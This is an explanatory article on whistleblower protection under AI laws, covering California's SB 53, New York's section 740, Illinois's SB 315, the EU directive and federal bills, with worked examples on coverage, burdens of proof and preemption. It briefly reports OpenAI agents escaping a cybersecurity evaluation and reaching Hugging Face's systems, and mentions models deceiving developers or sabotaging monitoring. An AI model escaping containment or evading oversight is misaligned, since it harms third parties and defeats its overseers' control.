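# Whistleblower protection in AI laws: emergency relief, legal privilege and the dispute over misuse

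## Why do AI laws protect whistleblowers, and which laws apply?

A whistleblower is someone, usually an employee, who reports wrongdoing or danger inside an organization to a person or body that can act on it. Whistleblower protection laws forbid employers to punish people for such reports. In the United States these laws have developed industry by industry, usually after the harm was done. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the accounting fraud at the energy company Enron, and the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010, after the financial crisis. Since 2025 legislators have been writing similar rules for artificial intelligence.

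These whistleblower protections are part of AI laws that depend heavily on what companies disclose about themselves. The leading American example is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. It applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts the heaviest duties on "large" ones, with annual revenue above $500 million. Large developers must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk (roughly, a risk that one incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage), and all frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state. Officials have little means of checking these documents from outside, but the staff who ran the tests can often tell whether they are true, which gives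 a legislature that relies on disclosure a reason to protect those staff.

Without a whistleblower law, an American employee has little protection against being dismissed for raising an alarm. Employment is at will by default, so an employer may dismiss a worker at any time, for any reason or none, unless a contract or a specific law forbids it. Montana is the exception among the states, requiring good cause once a probationary period has ended. Courts in most states also allow claims over dismissals that violate public policy, but they generally look for that policy in a constitution, statute or regulation. A worker's warning therefore usually has to concern a breach of law to support such a claim.

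Much of what worries people inside AI companies is legal, and existing whistleblower laws often don't cover warnings about it. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes this gap and argues for stronger federal rules. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" only when they come from government employees. Federal law protects private-sector workers only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most state laws cover only reports of legal violations. The article's test case is the July 2026 escape of OpenAI agents from a cybersecurity evaluation, in which the agents reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The article finds it unclear whether any law would have protected an employee who foresaw the escape and warned a government body.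 SB 53 was already in force, but it would have protected only an employee whose warning met its conditions, and a break-in at one software company is not clearly a catastrophic risk.

### The events of 2024

The issue reached the public through the case of Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024 with nearly $2 million in vested equity, which he had already earned. To be sure of keeping it, he had to sign an agreement never to disparage the company. He refused, risking the money so that he could speak about the technology he had helped build. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the law offered him very little protection, and OpenAI backed down after the press reported the terms.

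Unlike the usual whistleblower, Kokotajlo had not been dismissed for making a report. OpenAI instead threatened his equity to back a contract that would silence him after he left. A law that forbade only dismissal and demotion would not have covered that threat. A law that protected former employees against every kind of reprisal would have helped him only in part if, like most of the AI rules, it protected reports to regulators and managers but let the contract restrict criticism in the press.

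In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The signatories objected that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking openly about risks. They also said ordinary whistleblower law gave them little protection because it covers illegal conduct, and many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies, rather than legislators, to give up non-disparagement agreements that cover risk-related concerns, to set up an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent expert body, to allow open criticism as long as trade secrets are protected, and not to retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. Later laws contain partial counterparts to the first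 two requests. The fourth would protect employees who publish confidential material, which goes further than SB 53.

### One claim, from report to judgment

An engineer in San Francisco who tests a frontier developer's new models for dangerous abilities is probably a covered employee under SB 53, which uses the term for employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. She might write to a manager with authority over the matter that the company has skipped testing whether a model helps with biological weapons and that the model could contribute to a catastrophe. Her message would be a protected disclosure if it concerns a danger or violation that the law lists, it goes to someone the law names, and she has reasonable cause to believe it, even if she turns out to be wrong.

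In May the company dismisses her and tells her that it is cutting her team. If it dismissed her because of the message, it retaliated against her. Retaliation is the legal term for dismissal, demotion or other harm that an employer inflicts because of a protected disclosure. If the company cut the team to save money and would have cut her job anyway, the layoff was lawful.

A whistleblower's lawsuit can take years, and a win may come too late to return her to the work she was worried about, so she asks the judge for emergency relief, an order that protects her before the case is decided. If the company has threatened to dismiss her, this might be a temporary injunction that stops the dismissal. If she has already lost the job, she will want preliminary reinstatement, an order to take her back while the case continues.

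The case then moves to discovery, in which each side can demand documents and testimony from the other. Her lawyers ask for the emails in which managers chose whom to cut. The company hands over some and withholds others under legal privilege, which protects confidential lawyer-client communications and lawyers' preparatory work from disclosure. The evidence she obtains matters a great deal because employers seldom write down that they are punishing someone for reporting.

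In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said it fired her for sexually discriminating against a male colleague and denied any link with her objections. She denies the accusation. The timing alone fits both accounts. Sayidali and colleagues present the case as part of a pattern, though they concede that almost no outsider could prove retaliation.

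At trial, much depends on the burden of proof, which determines which side must prove a fact and how strongly. Under SB 53, the engineer must first show that her report contributed to the dismissal. If she does, the company must prove, to a higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. If she wins, the court may order the company to stop the retaliation and pay her lawyers, though most lawsuits settle before that point.

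Under the federal proposals, the same engineer would instead complain first to the Secretary of Labor, and could go to a federal court if the Secretary had issued no final decision after 180 days.

### The laws and their dates

| Law or proposal | Position in December 2026 | Key date | Source of the whistleblower rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force | 1 January 2026 | Labor Code, from section 1107 |
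| SB 315 (Illinois) | Law, not yet in effect | January 2027 | Its own provisions |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Law, not yet in effect | 1 January 2027 | None of its own; Labor Law section 740 applies |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | In force | Covers breaches of the AI Act from 2 August 2026 | National laws that carry out the directive |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792, H.R. 3460) | Pending in Congress | Before Congress since 15 May 2025 | The whole bill |
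| Amendment 6115 to the annual defense bill | Outcome open | June 2026 | Nearly the same text as the AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, since split up | 4 June 2026 | Section 113 |

Summaries of New York's RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) differ on whether it protects whistleblowers. An early version of the bill had a section against retaliation, but the legislature dropped it before passing the bill in 2025. The amendments of early 2026, which brought the act closer to California's SB 53, did not restore it. Summaries that say the act includes whistleblower rules are probably based on the early text or on the assumption that New York copied all of California's law.

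New York's AI workers are protected instead by section 740 of the state's Labor Law. Since January 2022 it has protected employees, former employees and many independent contractors, in every industry, against retaliation for what they report to a supervisor or a public body. The report may concern conduct that the worker reasonably believes to be illegal or to pose a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Before going to a public body, a worker must generally make a good-faith effort to tell the employer, with exceptions for cases such as imminent danger. Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the exception among the states because of section 740. On one point it gives workers more protection than California's AI law, because an engineer who warns of dangerous but lawful conduct does not have to show that it could kill 50 people.

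Europe has a different starting point because most European Union (EU) member states already require employers to have a reason for dismissal. The 2019 Whistleblower Directive requires each state to protect people who report breaches of EU law in listed areas, and Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, extends that protection to reports of breaches of the act. In practice, a worker in Paris or Berlin relies on the French or German statute that implements the directive.

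### The federal proposals

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who chairs the Judiciary Committee, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in the Senate in May 2025. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored the House version, which went to the Committee on Education and Workforce. The bill would protect whistleblowers who report violations of federal law on AI, security lapses that could let others steal the technology, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger. The protection for reporting dangers would fill the gap described in the 2024 letter. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, offered nearly the same text as amendment 6115 to the National Defense Authorization Act, a defense bill that often carries unrelated measures into law because Congress passes it every year.

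Neither route had produced a law by the start of December 2026. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) described the bill as still pending on 5 November, after Grassley had tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September. The defense bill was still under negotiation on 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), so the amendment's fate was also undecided. The 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed will lapse and have to be reintroduced. The next Congress will have Democratic majorities in both chambers, which does not obviously hurt a measure with sponsors in both parties but will change who runs the committees.

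The third proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft of nearly 270 pages by Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Its section 113 would forbid employers to retaliate against current or former employees and contractors for reporting an "AI violation", and would award double back pay to those who win their cases. The two representatives later divided the draft into 11 bills for different committees. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in mid-September that none had reached the House floor. The safety provisions went into a separate measure, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists nine sections for that act, none of them on whistleblowers. This may be because the FRONTIER Act went to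 the committees on commerce and science, while Obernolte's own whistleblower bill was already before the committee that handles labor.

### Would federal law displace the state rules?

Congress can override, or "preempt", state law. Section 121 of the draft Great American AI Act would preempt for three years any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". It would not preempt generally applicable state laws, common-law remedies, or state rules on what happens once a model is in use.

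New York's section 740 is safe under that wording because it applies to employers of every kind. California's general whistleblower statute, which covers reports of illegal conduct, and ordinary lawsuits for wrongful dismissal are also safe. The whistleblower provisions of SB 53 and SB 315 are in doubt because they apply only to AI developers, which makes them hard to describe as general law.

Accounts of the draft's effect differ. The office of Trahan, who co-wrote the draft, has said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the office counted whistleblower standards among the matters that belong at federal level. The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) was more cautious, concluding that the clause "could" reach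 the three laws. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported instead that the draft would leave Illinois's SB 315 in place. The account from Trahan's office is better evidence of the draft's purpose than a newspaper's paraphrase, but a court would begin with the words of the clause.

Those words leave room for the state rules. Section 1107 of the Labor Code can be read as regulating employment rather than the development of models, since a ban on retaliation limits whom a company may punish, not which models it may train. On the opposing reading, SB 53 is a single scheme in which protecting employees helps enforce the duties on developers, and the draft would be unlikely to include its own whistleblower section if California's were meant to remain in force alongside it. The first reading seems better, but not by enough for an employee to rely on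 it. If she sued under SB 53, the company could raise preemption as a defense, and she would have to win that argument before a court considered her dismissal.

If the draft displaced SB 53, employees could lose protection for warnings about catastrophic dangers that break no law. SB 53 covers those warnings, while the draft defines an AI violation as a breach of federal law or regulation related to AI. However, section 113 of the draft also protects disclosures "under paragraphs (8) and (9)" of a civil-service statute, and paragraph (8) includes warnings of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. If courts applied that phrase to private companies, the draft would protect more warnings than SB 53 does. But the statute was written for federal employees, and the draft does not make clear how it would apply to anyone else. The preemption clause would expire after three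 years, while section 113 has no end date.

The successor bill, the FRONTIER Act, poses less of a threat. According to a July summary from Trahan's office, it would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for catastrophic risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. The summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets, but retaliation against employees falls in none of those three areas. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would turn the clause into a floor, so that more protective state laws would stand. Ten days later, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted that she had not released the full text and that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes.

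## Who is protected, and for which reports?

A whistleblower law protects a report only if the person making it belongs to a group the law covers, the subject is on the law's list, the person has adequate grounds for believing what they report, and the report goes to a recipient the law accepts. An engineer who fails to meet even one of these conditions has no claim under that law, even if her report turns out to be true.

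| Law | People | Subject | Belief | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employees in any industry | Violation of law | Reasonable cause | Government agencies, managers, colleagues able to investigate or correct |
| SB 53, section 1107.1 | Covered employees of frontier developers | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or violation of SB 53 | Reasonable cause | Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, covered employees able to investigate or correct |
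| SB 315, section 20 (from January 2027) | Covered employees of frontier developers | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or violation of SB 315 | Reasonable cause | As in SB 53, plus the state emergency agency |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Employees in any industry | Violation of law, or substantial and specific danger | Good faith | Government agencies, supervisors, officers, board members |
| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Employees, former employees, many contractors | Violation of law, or substantial and specific danger | Reasonable belief | Supervisors, and public bodies, usually after telling the employer |
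| Federal bill | Employees and contractors, current or former | Violation of federal law, failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, or security lapse | Reasonable belief | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers, colleagues who seem able to act |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, contractors, suppliers, shareholders, job applicants and others | Breach of EU law in listed areas | Reasonable grounds | Internal channels, national authorities, and the public in limited cases |

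### California's two rules

An employee of an AI company in California can rely on two rules. One is Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, the state's general whistleblower law, which protects employees in every industry who report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of state or federal law. It does not protect employees who report a danger that breaks no law.

SB 53 kept the general rule and gave employees much more to report under it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers to comply with the risk frameworks they publish. It also requires frontier developers of every size to report critical safety incidents within 15 days and bars them from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A breach of any of these duties violates state law, so any employee may report it, including an accountant who learns that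 the company skipped a test it had promised in its framework.

Before SB 53, skipping that test would usually have been lawful. Governor Newsom convened a working group on frontier models after he vetoed an earlier AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) quotes the group's observation that a company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law. SB 53 closed that gap for large frontier developers. Smaller ones need no framework, so their staff have fewer violations to report. Each large developer writes its own framework, and if its promises are vague, an employee will struggle to show that the company broke them.

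SB 53's whistleblower rule, section 1107.1, applies only to covered employees. They may report a danger even if it violates no law, provided that it results from a catastrophic risk. The section also forbids frontier developers to block covered employees' reports by contract, while the general rule only forbids employers to block reports through a "rule, regulation, or policy". SB 53 does not mention former employees.

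### Who counts as a covered employee?

How many people are "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" depends on what a critical safety incident is, and SB 53 lists four kinds:

- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts) that leads to harm;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
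- a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research organization Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), gives two readings of which employees the law protects. On a broad reading, it could protect a large share of a company's staff, including anyone with some responsibility for information security, because they help prevent the theft of model weights. On a narrow reading, it protects only the safety team, or only those on the team who work on catastrophic risk. LawAI expects that most employees whose work relates to AI safety are covered, but it considers the question open and thinks a court may have to settle it.

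The text of SB 53 gives the broad reading some support. The law defines critical safety incidents differently for companies' reporting duties and for its whistleblower rules. Under the reporting duties, theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Under the whistleblower rules, it also counts if it results in damage to, or loss of, property. Few security engineers expect a theft of weights to injure anybody, but nearly all of them work to prevent the loss of valuable property. SB 53 also instructs courts to construe it liberally. However, the Legislature chose a limiting phrase, which would limit very little if it covered most of the company.

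A security engineer or a model evaluator therefore has a good case for being covered, while a product manager or a recruiter probably does not. Coverage is harder to judge for people in between, such as a researcher who trains models and sometimes reviews safety results. SB 53 requires a frontier developer either to post a notice of rights in the workplace or to send each covered employee a written notice every year. If her company sends the notice only to selected staff, she may be able to tell whether it regards her as covered, but a posted notice would not show this.

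### Why contractors are outside SB 53

Earlier versions of SB 53 protected contractors, but legislators removed that protection late in the bill's passage. The Assembly committee listed the removal among several changes meant "to address opposition concerns". Other changes on the list raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits. The committee also noted that removing contractors leaves outside auditors and red-teamers (people hired to attack a model to find its weaknesses) without protection under the whistleblower rules.

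The removal brought the AI rule into line with section 1102.5, which also covers only employees, but it fits the industry badly. According to LawAI, frontier companies often hire contractors for long engagements and important roles, including management, and rely on them for red-teaming and safety evaluations. Some long-term contractors who work full-time for one company could argue in court that they are really employees. That argument is of little help to a contractor deciding whether to report a concern, because she would learn whether it works only after being dismissed and filing a lawsuit.

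Some other laws and bills protect contractors better than SB 53 does. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, introduced in the U.S. Congress in 2025, would cover independent contractors and former contractors on the same terms as employees. New York's section 740 already protects many independent contractors. The EU Whistleblower Directive goes furthest, protecting contractors, suppliers, shareholders, trainees and job applicants, as well as colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation for someone else's report. SB 53 does not protect family members, which LawAI considers a real deterrent to reporting in the Bay Area, where both partners in a couple often work in AI.

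The retaliation section that New York's legislators dropped from the RAISE Act also covered contractors and subcontractors, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The early bill protected employees only if they reported a "substantial risk of critical harm", meaning death or injury to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage, according to Whistleblower Network News' *New York’s Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* (2025). Section 740 of New York's Labor Law has no such minimum, so the loss is smaller than it looks.

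### How much harm must be at stake?

SB 53 sets its highest bar for covered employees who report a danger rather than a violation. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's work creates a "specific and substantial danger" to the public stemming from a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work on the model will materially contribute to a single incident that harms more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

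In that incident the model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evade the control of its developer or user. Risks from the federal government's lawful activity do not count, nor do risks from information that is already publicly accessible elsewhere in similar form. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

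These conditions exclude some serious dangers. LawAI points out that a foreseeable risk of 49 deaths would not qualify, and that a model that could kill hundreds of people at different times and in different ways might never cause a single qualifying incident. A chatbot that encouraged vulnerable users to harm themselves would be an example. A cyberattack that a person directs the model to carry out also falls outside the listed routes, whatever its scale.

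A risk of $2 billion in purely financial loss can meet the property threshold for a catastrophic risk, but the employee must still report a danger to public health or safety. She might not meet that requirement unless the loss also endangered people, for instance by shutting down hospitals or the power supply.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copies California's definitions of covered employee and catastrophic risk almost word for word. But Illinois workers have much wider protection, because the state's general Whistleblower Act already protects any employee who reports a "substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety", with no minimum number of deaths. SB 315 adds violations of the new AI act to that general law. Sayidali and colleagues single out New York for protecting reports of dangers that break no law,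 but the wording of the Illinois Whistleblower Act covers such reports too.

New York's Section 740 once protected only reports of illegal conduct that also endangered public health or safety. According to a 2025 New York State court decision, judges routinely dismissed claims when the violation created no specific danger to public health. Legislators objected that an employee who reported tax evasion or sexual harassment could lose her job with no remedy. The current text, on the New York State Senate website, also protects employees who object to the conduct or refuse to take part in it.

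The federal bill also uses the phrase "substantial and specific danger" and extends it to national security. The bill applies to employers of any size, with no threshold for computing power or revenue. LawAI considers the danger clause the bill's most important feature.

That clause, however, protects reports of a "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, not reports of the danger itself. If an engineer is the first to notice a risk and tells her manager the same day, the company has not yet had a chance to respond, so on a strict reading she has reported no failure. A court could avoid that result by treating the company's decision to go ahead without safeguards as the failure, and the bill's purpose favors that reading. The bill's other category covers only violations of federal law, so a breach of SB 53 would qualify only if it also involved a danger of the required kind.

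### What must the employee believe?

SB 53 sets a stricter standard for protection from retaliation than for using the company's anonymous reporting channel. An employee may use the channel if she believes "in good faith" that her information indicates a danger or a violation, which mainly requires honesty. To be protected from retaliation, she must have "reasonable cause to believe" it, so her evidence must also be good enough for a reasonable person in her position to reach the same view.

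An analyst might see one odd entry in a model's logs, sincerely conclude that the model is sabotaging its own monitoring, and file an anonymous report. This is a proper use of the channel, but if the company works out who she is and demotes her, she has no claim under section 1107.1 unless that single entry gave her reasonable cause. LawAI identified this gap, which section 1102.5 does not fill because it also requires reasonable cause. In Illinois, she could turn to the general Whistleblower Act, which requires only a good-faith belief.

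Commentators disagree about how demanding SB 53's "reasonable cause" standard is. LawAI considers it friendly to whistleblowers and consistent with existing California law. Luskin, a researcher at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, argues in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (2025) that employees would have to show a foreseeable and material risk and more than a good-faith concern, and regards this as a departure from standard whistleblower law.

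The words "reasonable cause" are ordinary, and an employee does not have to prove that the catastrophe would have happened. But what she must reasonably believe is unusually complicated. A nurse who reports contaminated equipment needs grounds to think that it could hurt patients, while an AI evaluator needs grounds to think that a failure could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in one incident, in one of the ways the law lists. Because there are no agreed methods for estimating such risks, a company's lawyers can more easily call her belief unreasonable.

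### Where can the report go?

Under SB 53, a covered employee may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem. She doesn't have to tell the company first. Luskin notes that the law does not specify whether it means the state or the federal Attorney General, or whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority. The federal bill expressly covers reports to members and committees of Congress. It also protects an employee who reports to a colleague she reasonably but wrongly believes has authority to address the problem, whereas under SB 53 the colleague must actually have it.

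California's Office of Emergency Services receives companies' incident reports but is not among the recipients for covered employees' warnings of danger, which LawAI finds odd. An employee may still report a violation of law to the office under section 1102.5, because the office is a government agency.

A large frontier developer must provide a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must send the person who reported a monthly update on its investigation and any action it has taken, so it needs a system that can pass messages to someone whose name it does not know. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. SB 315 requires the same channel in Illinois.

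The quarterly report matters because it takes a concern past managers who might want to bury it. Anonymity is harder to secure, because if a company opens the channel only to covered employees, there may be few people who could have written a given report, and its technical details can narrow the field further. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not expressly forbid a company from trying to identify the reporter. The law also does not define what makes the channel "reasonable", so a company could put its own legal department in charge, although those lawyers owe their duty to the company.

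A covered employee may report outside the company by calling the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. According to the Assembly committee's summary, officials must keep the caller's identity confidential during their initial review. SB 53 also exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests. Illinois seems to have intended the same exemption but attached it to reports made under section 30 of its act, while the whistleblower rules are in section 20. Unless legislators correct the reference, someone could argue that the exemption does not cover whistleblower reports.

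None of the American laws in the table expressly protects a report to the press or the public. AIWI and CARMA's *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026), a proposal from two AI policy groups, would add protection for public disclosure to the federal bill when other reporting has failed or is futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. Similarly, the EU directive protects public disclosure mainly when authorities have failed to act in time, or when the person has reasonable grounds to believe that the public faces an imminent or manifest danger. Section 740 is stricter. Under the text in New York State's *NY Whistleblower Law* (2025), a worker must usually try to tell the employer before reporting even to a public body.

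### Europe and the British consultation

The EU directive covers more people than any of the American laws, but it protects only reports of breaches of EU law. These include conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule and potential breaches that are very likely to occur, so an employee need not wait for the harm. The directive does not require countries to protect reports of a danger that no rule addresses, but some countries go further. French law also protects reports of a threat to the general interest, which could include a lawful but dangerous test.

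For AI companies, the AI Act's requirements therefore matter most. The Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and it presumes that a model carries such risks once its training exceeds 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. An employee who reports that her company has ignored such a risk is reporting a breach, and she does not have to show that the risk would kill a particular number of people. SB 53 requires internal channels only at AI companies, whereas the directive requires most employers with at least 50 workers to have one, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months.

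Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 lists the kinds of wrongdoing that workers may report, including crimes, breaches of legal obligations and dangers to any individual's health or safety. It covers likely harm as well as harm that has already happened. A UK consultation has raised the possibility of adding AI risks to the list. This would change little for a model that might injure people, since danger to one person is already enough. It could matter more for risks that are serious but neither illegal nor clearly physical, such as a company losing control of a model that has not yet hurt anyone. Workers would also not have to argue that an unfamiliar technical problem fits a category written in the 1990s.

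### Would a warning about the Hugging Face escape have counted?

Suppose that before July 2026 an OpenAI employee had warned her manager in writing that the agents in a planned cybersecurity test might escape their enclosure and attack another company's systems. The warning would have been accurate, since OpenAI's agents did reach Hugging Face. Whether the law would have protected her depends on where she worked, what her job was and how she worded the message.

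In California, a covered employee could have described the warning as one about catastrophic risk. An autonomous cyberattack and a model evading its developer's control are both on the list, but the scale of the harm would be harder to show. A break-in at one software company would not normally endanger 50 lives, and a fall in that company's share value would not count towards the $1 billion. Her position would have been stronger if she had explained how the attack might spread through the models that Hugging Face hosts to hospitals or other safety-critical services. A message that said only "the agents could attack someone" would probably have failed.

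She had a better argument if OpenAI was departing from its own framework. LawAI already counted OpenAI as a large frontier developer in January 2026, so the company had to follow the framework it had published. The framework must address risks from internal use, including a model getting around oversight. If OpenAI had promised certain safeguards for such tests and she had reasonable cause to believe it was omitting them, she was reporting a present violation of state law. Section 1102.5 would then have protected her whether or not she was a covered employee. But this argument required her to know what OpenAI had promised in the framework and to connect her warning to it, and an engineer writing in a hurry may not do either.

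In New York or Illinois, she would not have needed a forecast of 50 deaths, because New York's Section 740 and the Illinois Whistleblower Act protect a warning to a supervisor about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. A court might still have doubted whether an attack on a software company endangers the public, so the likely effects on people would matter there too. Illinois's new frontier AI act was not yet in effect in July 2026, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives January 2028 as the date for the act's framework duty.

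Had the federal bill been law, it would probably have protected her if the company had gone ahead without acting on a known danger, though she would have had to show that the danger concerned public safety or national security. A first warning would have faced the "failure to respond" problem. Her protection in the EU is less certain. Inadequate safeguards could breach the AI Act's rules for the most capable models, but the act exempts much research and testing done before a model reaches the market. The directive also began to cover breaches of the act only on 2 August 2026, after the escape.

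Sayidali and colleagues found it unclear whether any law would have protected an employee who warned a government body. The framework argument reduces that doubt for a California employee who can point to a broken promise, because section 1102.5 covers reports to government agencies as well as to managers. It remains unclear whether the law would protect an employee who could point only to the danger.

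### Narrow or wide?

The best argument for protecting a narrow group is that their reports are better informed, which LawAI counts as an advantage of SB 53's design. The staff who assess critical safety incidents understand the evidence better than most of their colleagues. A smaller protected group also means fewer weak claims to investigate and fewer opportunities to misuse whistleblower law in a layoff, which a later section discusses.

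California's main business groups wanted even narrower rules. In a joint letter, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet argued that whistleblower law should stay tied to illegal acts, so that everyone knows which reports qualify. They wrote that people in research and development may disagree sharply about what counts as a risk, and that "specific and substantial danger" leaves too much to interpretation. They also objected to special rules for one industry when existing law already covered AI.

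The concern about clarity is fair, but the claim about existing law is weak. A general statute that protects only reports of illegality does not cover reports of dangerous acts that no law forbids, which is the gap Newsom's working group identified. The letter also cited the Sarbanes-Oxley Act as protecting employees who report dangers to public health or safety, but that act's whistleblower section covers fraud and securities violations.

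Luskin argues for wide scope, objecting that SB 53 leaves out contractors, consultants, external auditors and employees whose work does not directly concern critical incidents. She also warns that companies will litigate every qualification in the definitions. The cost and doubt this creates could keep people silent even when the law would have protected them. She illustrates the exclusion for lawful government activity with the atomic testing in Nevada, which was lawful but harmed people's health.

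The argument that protection should be limited to people who can make informed reports does not justify excluding contractors. An outside red-teamer who has spent a month attacking a model may know more about its dangers than most of the company's safety staff. If expertise is the reason for limiting protection, the law should base it on the work a person does rather than the type of contract she has.

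The casualty threshold is easier to defend because it reserves special protection for the gravest dangers, but it does not provide the clarity that the business groups asked for. The number 50 is precise, but an employee can only roughly estimate how many people a new kind of failure might kill. "Substantial and specific danger" is vaguer but easier to apply, because she has to describe a danger rather than count its victims. New York's experience is also some evidence against a narrow list of subjects. Courts there dismissed claims because the report was on the wrong subject, though those dismissals don't show how many of the claims would have succeeded under a wider law.

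## What must a dismissed employee prove, and what can they win?

Suppose the San Francisco engineer's warning met every condition in SB 53 and the company dismissed her three months later. She still has to link the dismissal to the warning. The company will give another reason, such as poor performance or a smaller budget, which may be partly true. The outcome then depends on the burden of proof.

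### The two stages in California

Under the text in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), a dismissed employee must first show "by a preponderance of the evidence" that retaliation was "a contributing factor" in her dismissal. This means showing that retaliation was more likely than not a cause, though not necessarily the only one, so she can pass this stage even if the company also had a good reason to dismiss her.

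A dismissed employee will usually have to rely on circumstantial evidence. Her case is stronger if the managers who decided to dismiss her knew about her report and acted soon after it, kept colleagues with similar records who had reported nothing, or changed their explanation over time.

If she proves that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her "for legitimate, independent reasons" even if she had never made the report. The law firm AALRR, in *California Supreme Court Confirms Worker Friendly Evidentiary Standard for Whistleblower Retaliation Claims*, explains this standard as a high probability that a fact is true. A jury that thinks the company would probably have dismissed her anyway, but isn't confident of it, should therefore decide for her. If the company meets the standard, it wins even though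 her report played a part.

Records from before the warning are the company's best evidence. If a manager wrote in March that the engineer kept missing deadlines and should go, and the engineer sent her warning in April, the company has a strong defense. That defense is weak if the first criticism in her file dates from the week after the warning. Fisher Phillips' *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law* (2025), written for employers about the federal bill, similarly advises that a thorough personnel process showing the decision was fair and consistent is among the best defenses.

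### Why the employee need not disprove the company's reason

SB 53 took this two-stage rule almost word for word from section 1102.6 of the Labor Code, which governs claims under California's general whistleblower law. The Legislature added section 1102.6 in 2003, after the scandals at Enron and the telephone company WorldCom. For nearly two decades, some courts instead applied an older test from *McDonnell Douglas v. Green*, a 1973 case on job discrimination. Under that test, the employer only has to offer a lawful reason for the dismissal, and the employee must then prove that the reason is a pretext.

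The California Supreme Court ended the confusion in a case brought by Wallen Lawson, who stocked and promoted the paint manufacturer PPG's products in Lowe's home improvement stores. He said that his supervisor told him to tint slow-selling paint to colors that customers had not ordered, so that Lowe's would have to sell it at a deep discount and PPG would not have to buy it back. Lawson complained twice to PPG's ethics hotline and told the supervisor that he would not take part. PPG investigated and told the supervisor to stop, but left him in charge of Lawson's evaluations. Lawson was also missing sales targets and was on a performance improvement plan. Some months later, the supervisor and that supervisor's manager recommended dismissing Lawson, and PPG dismissed him.

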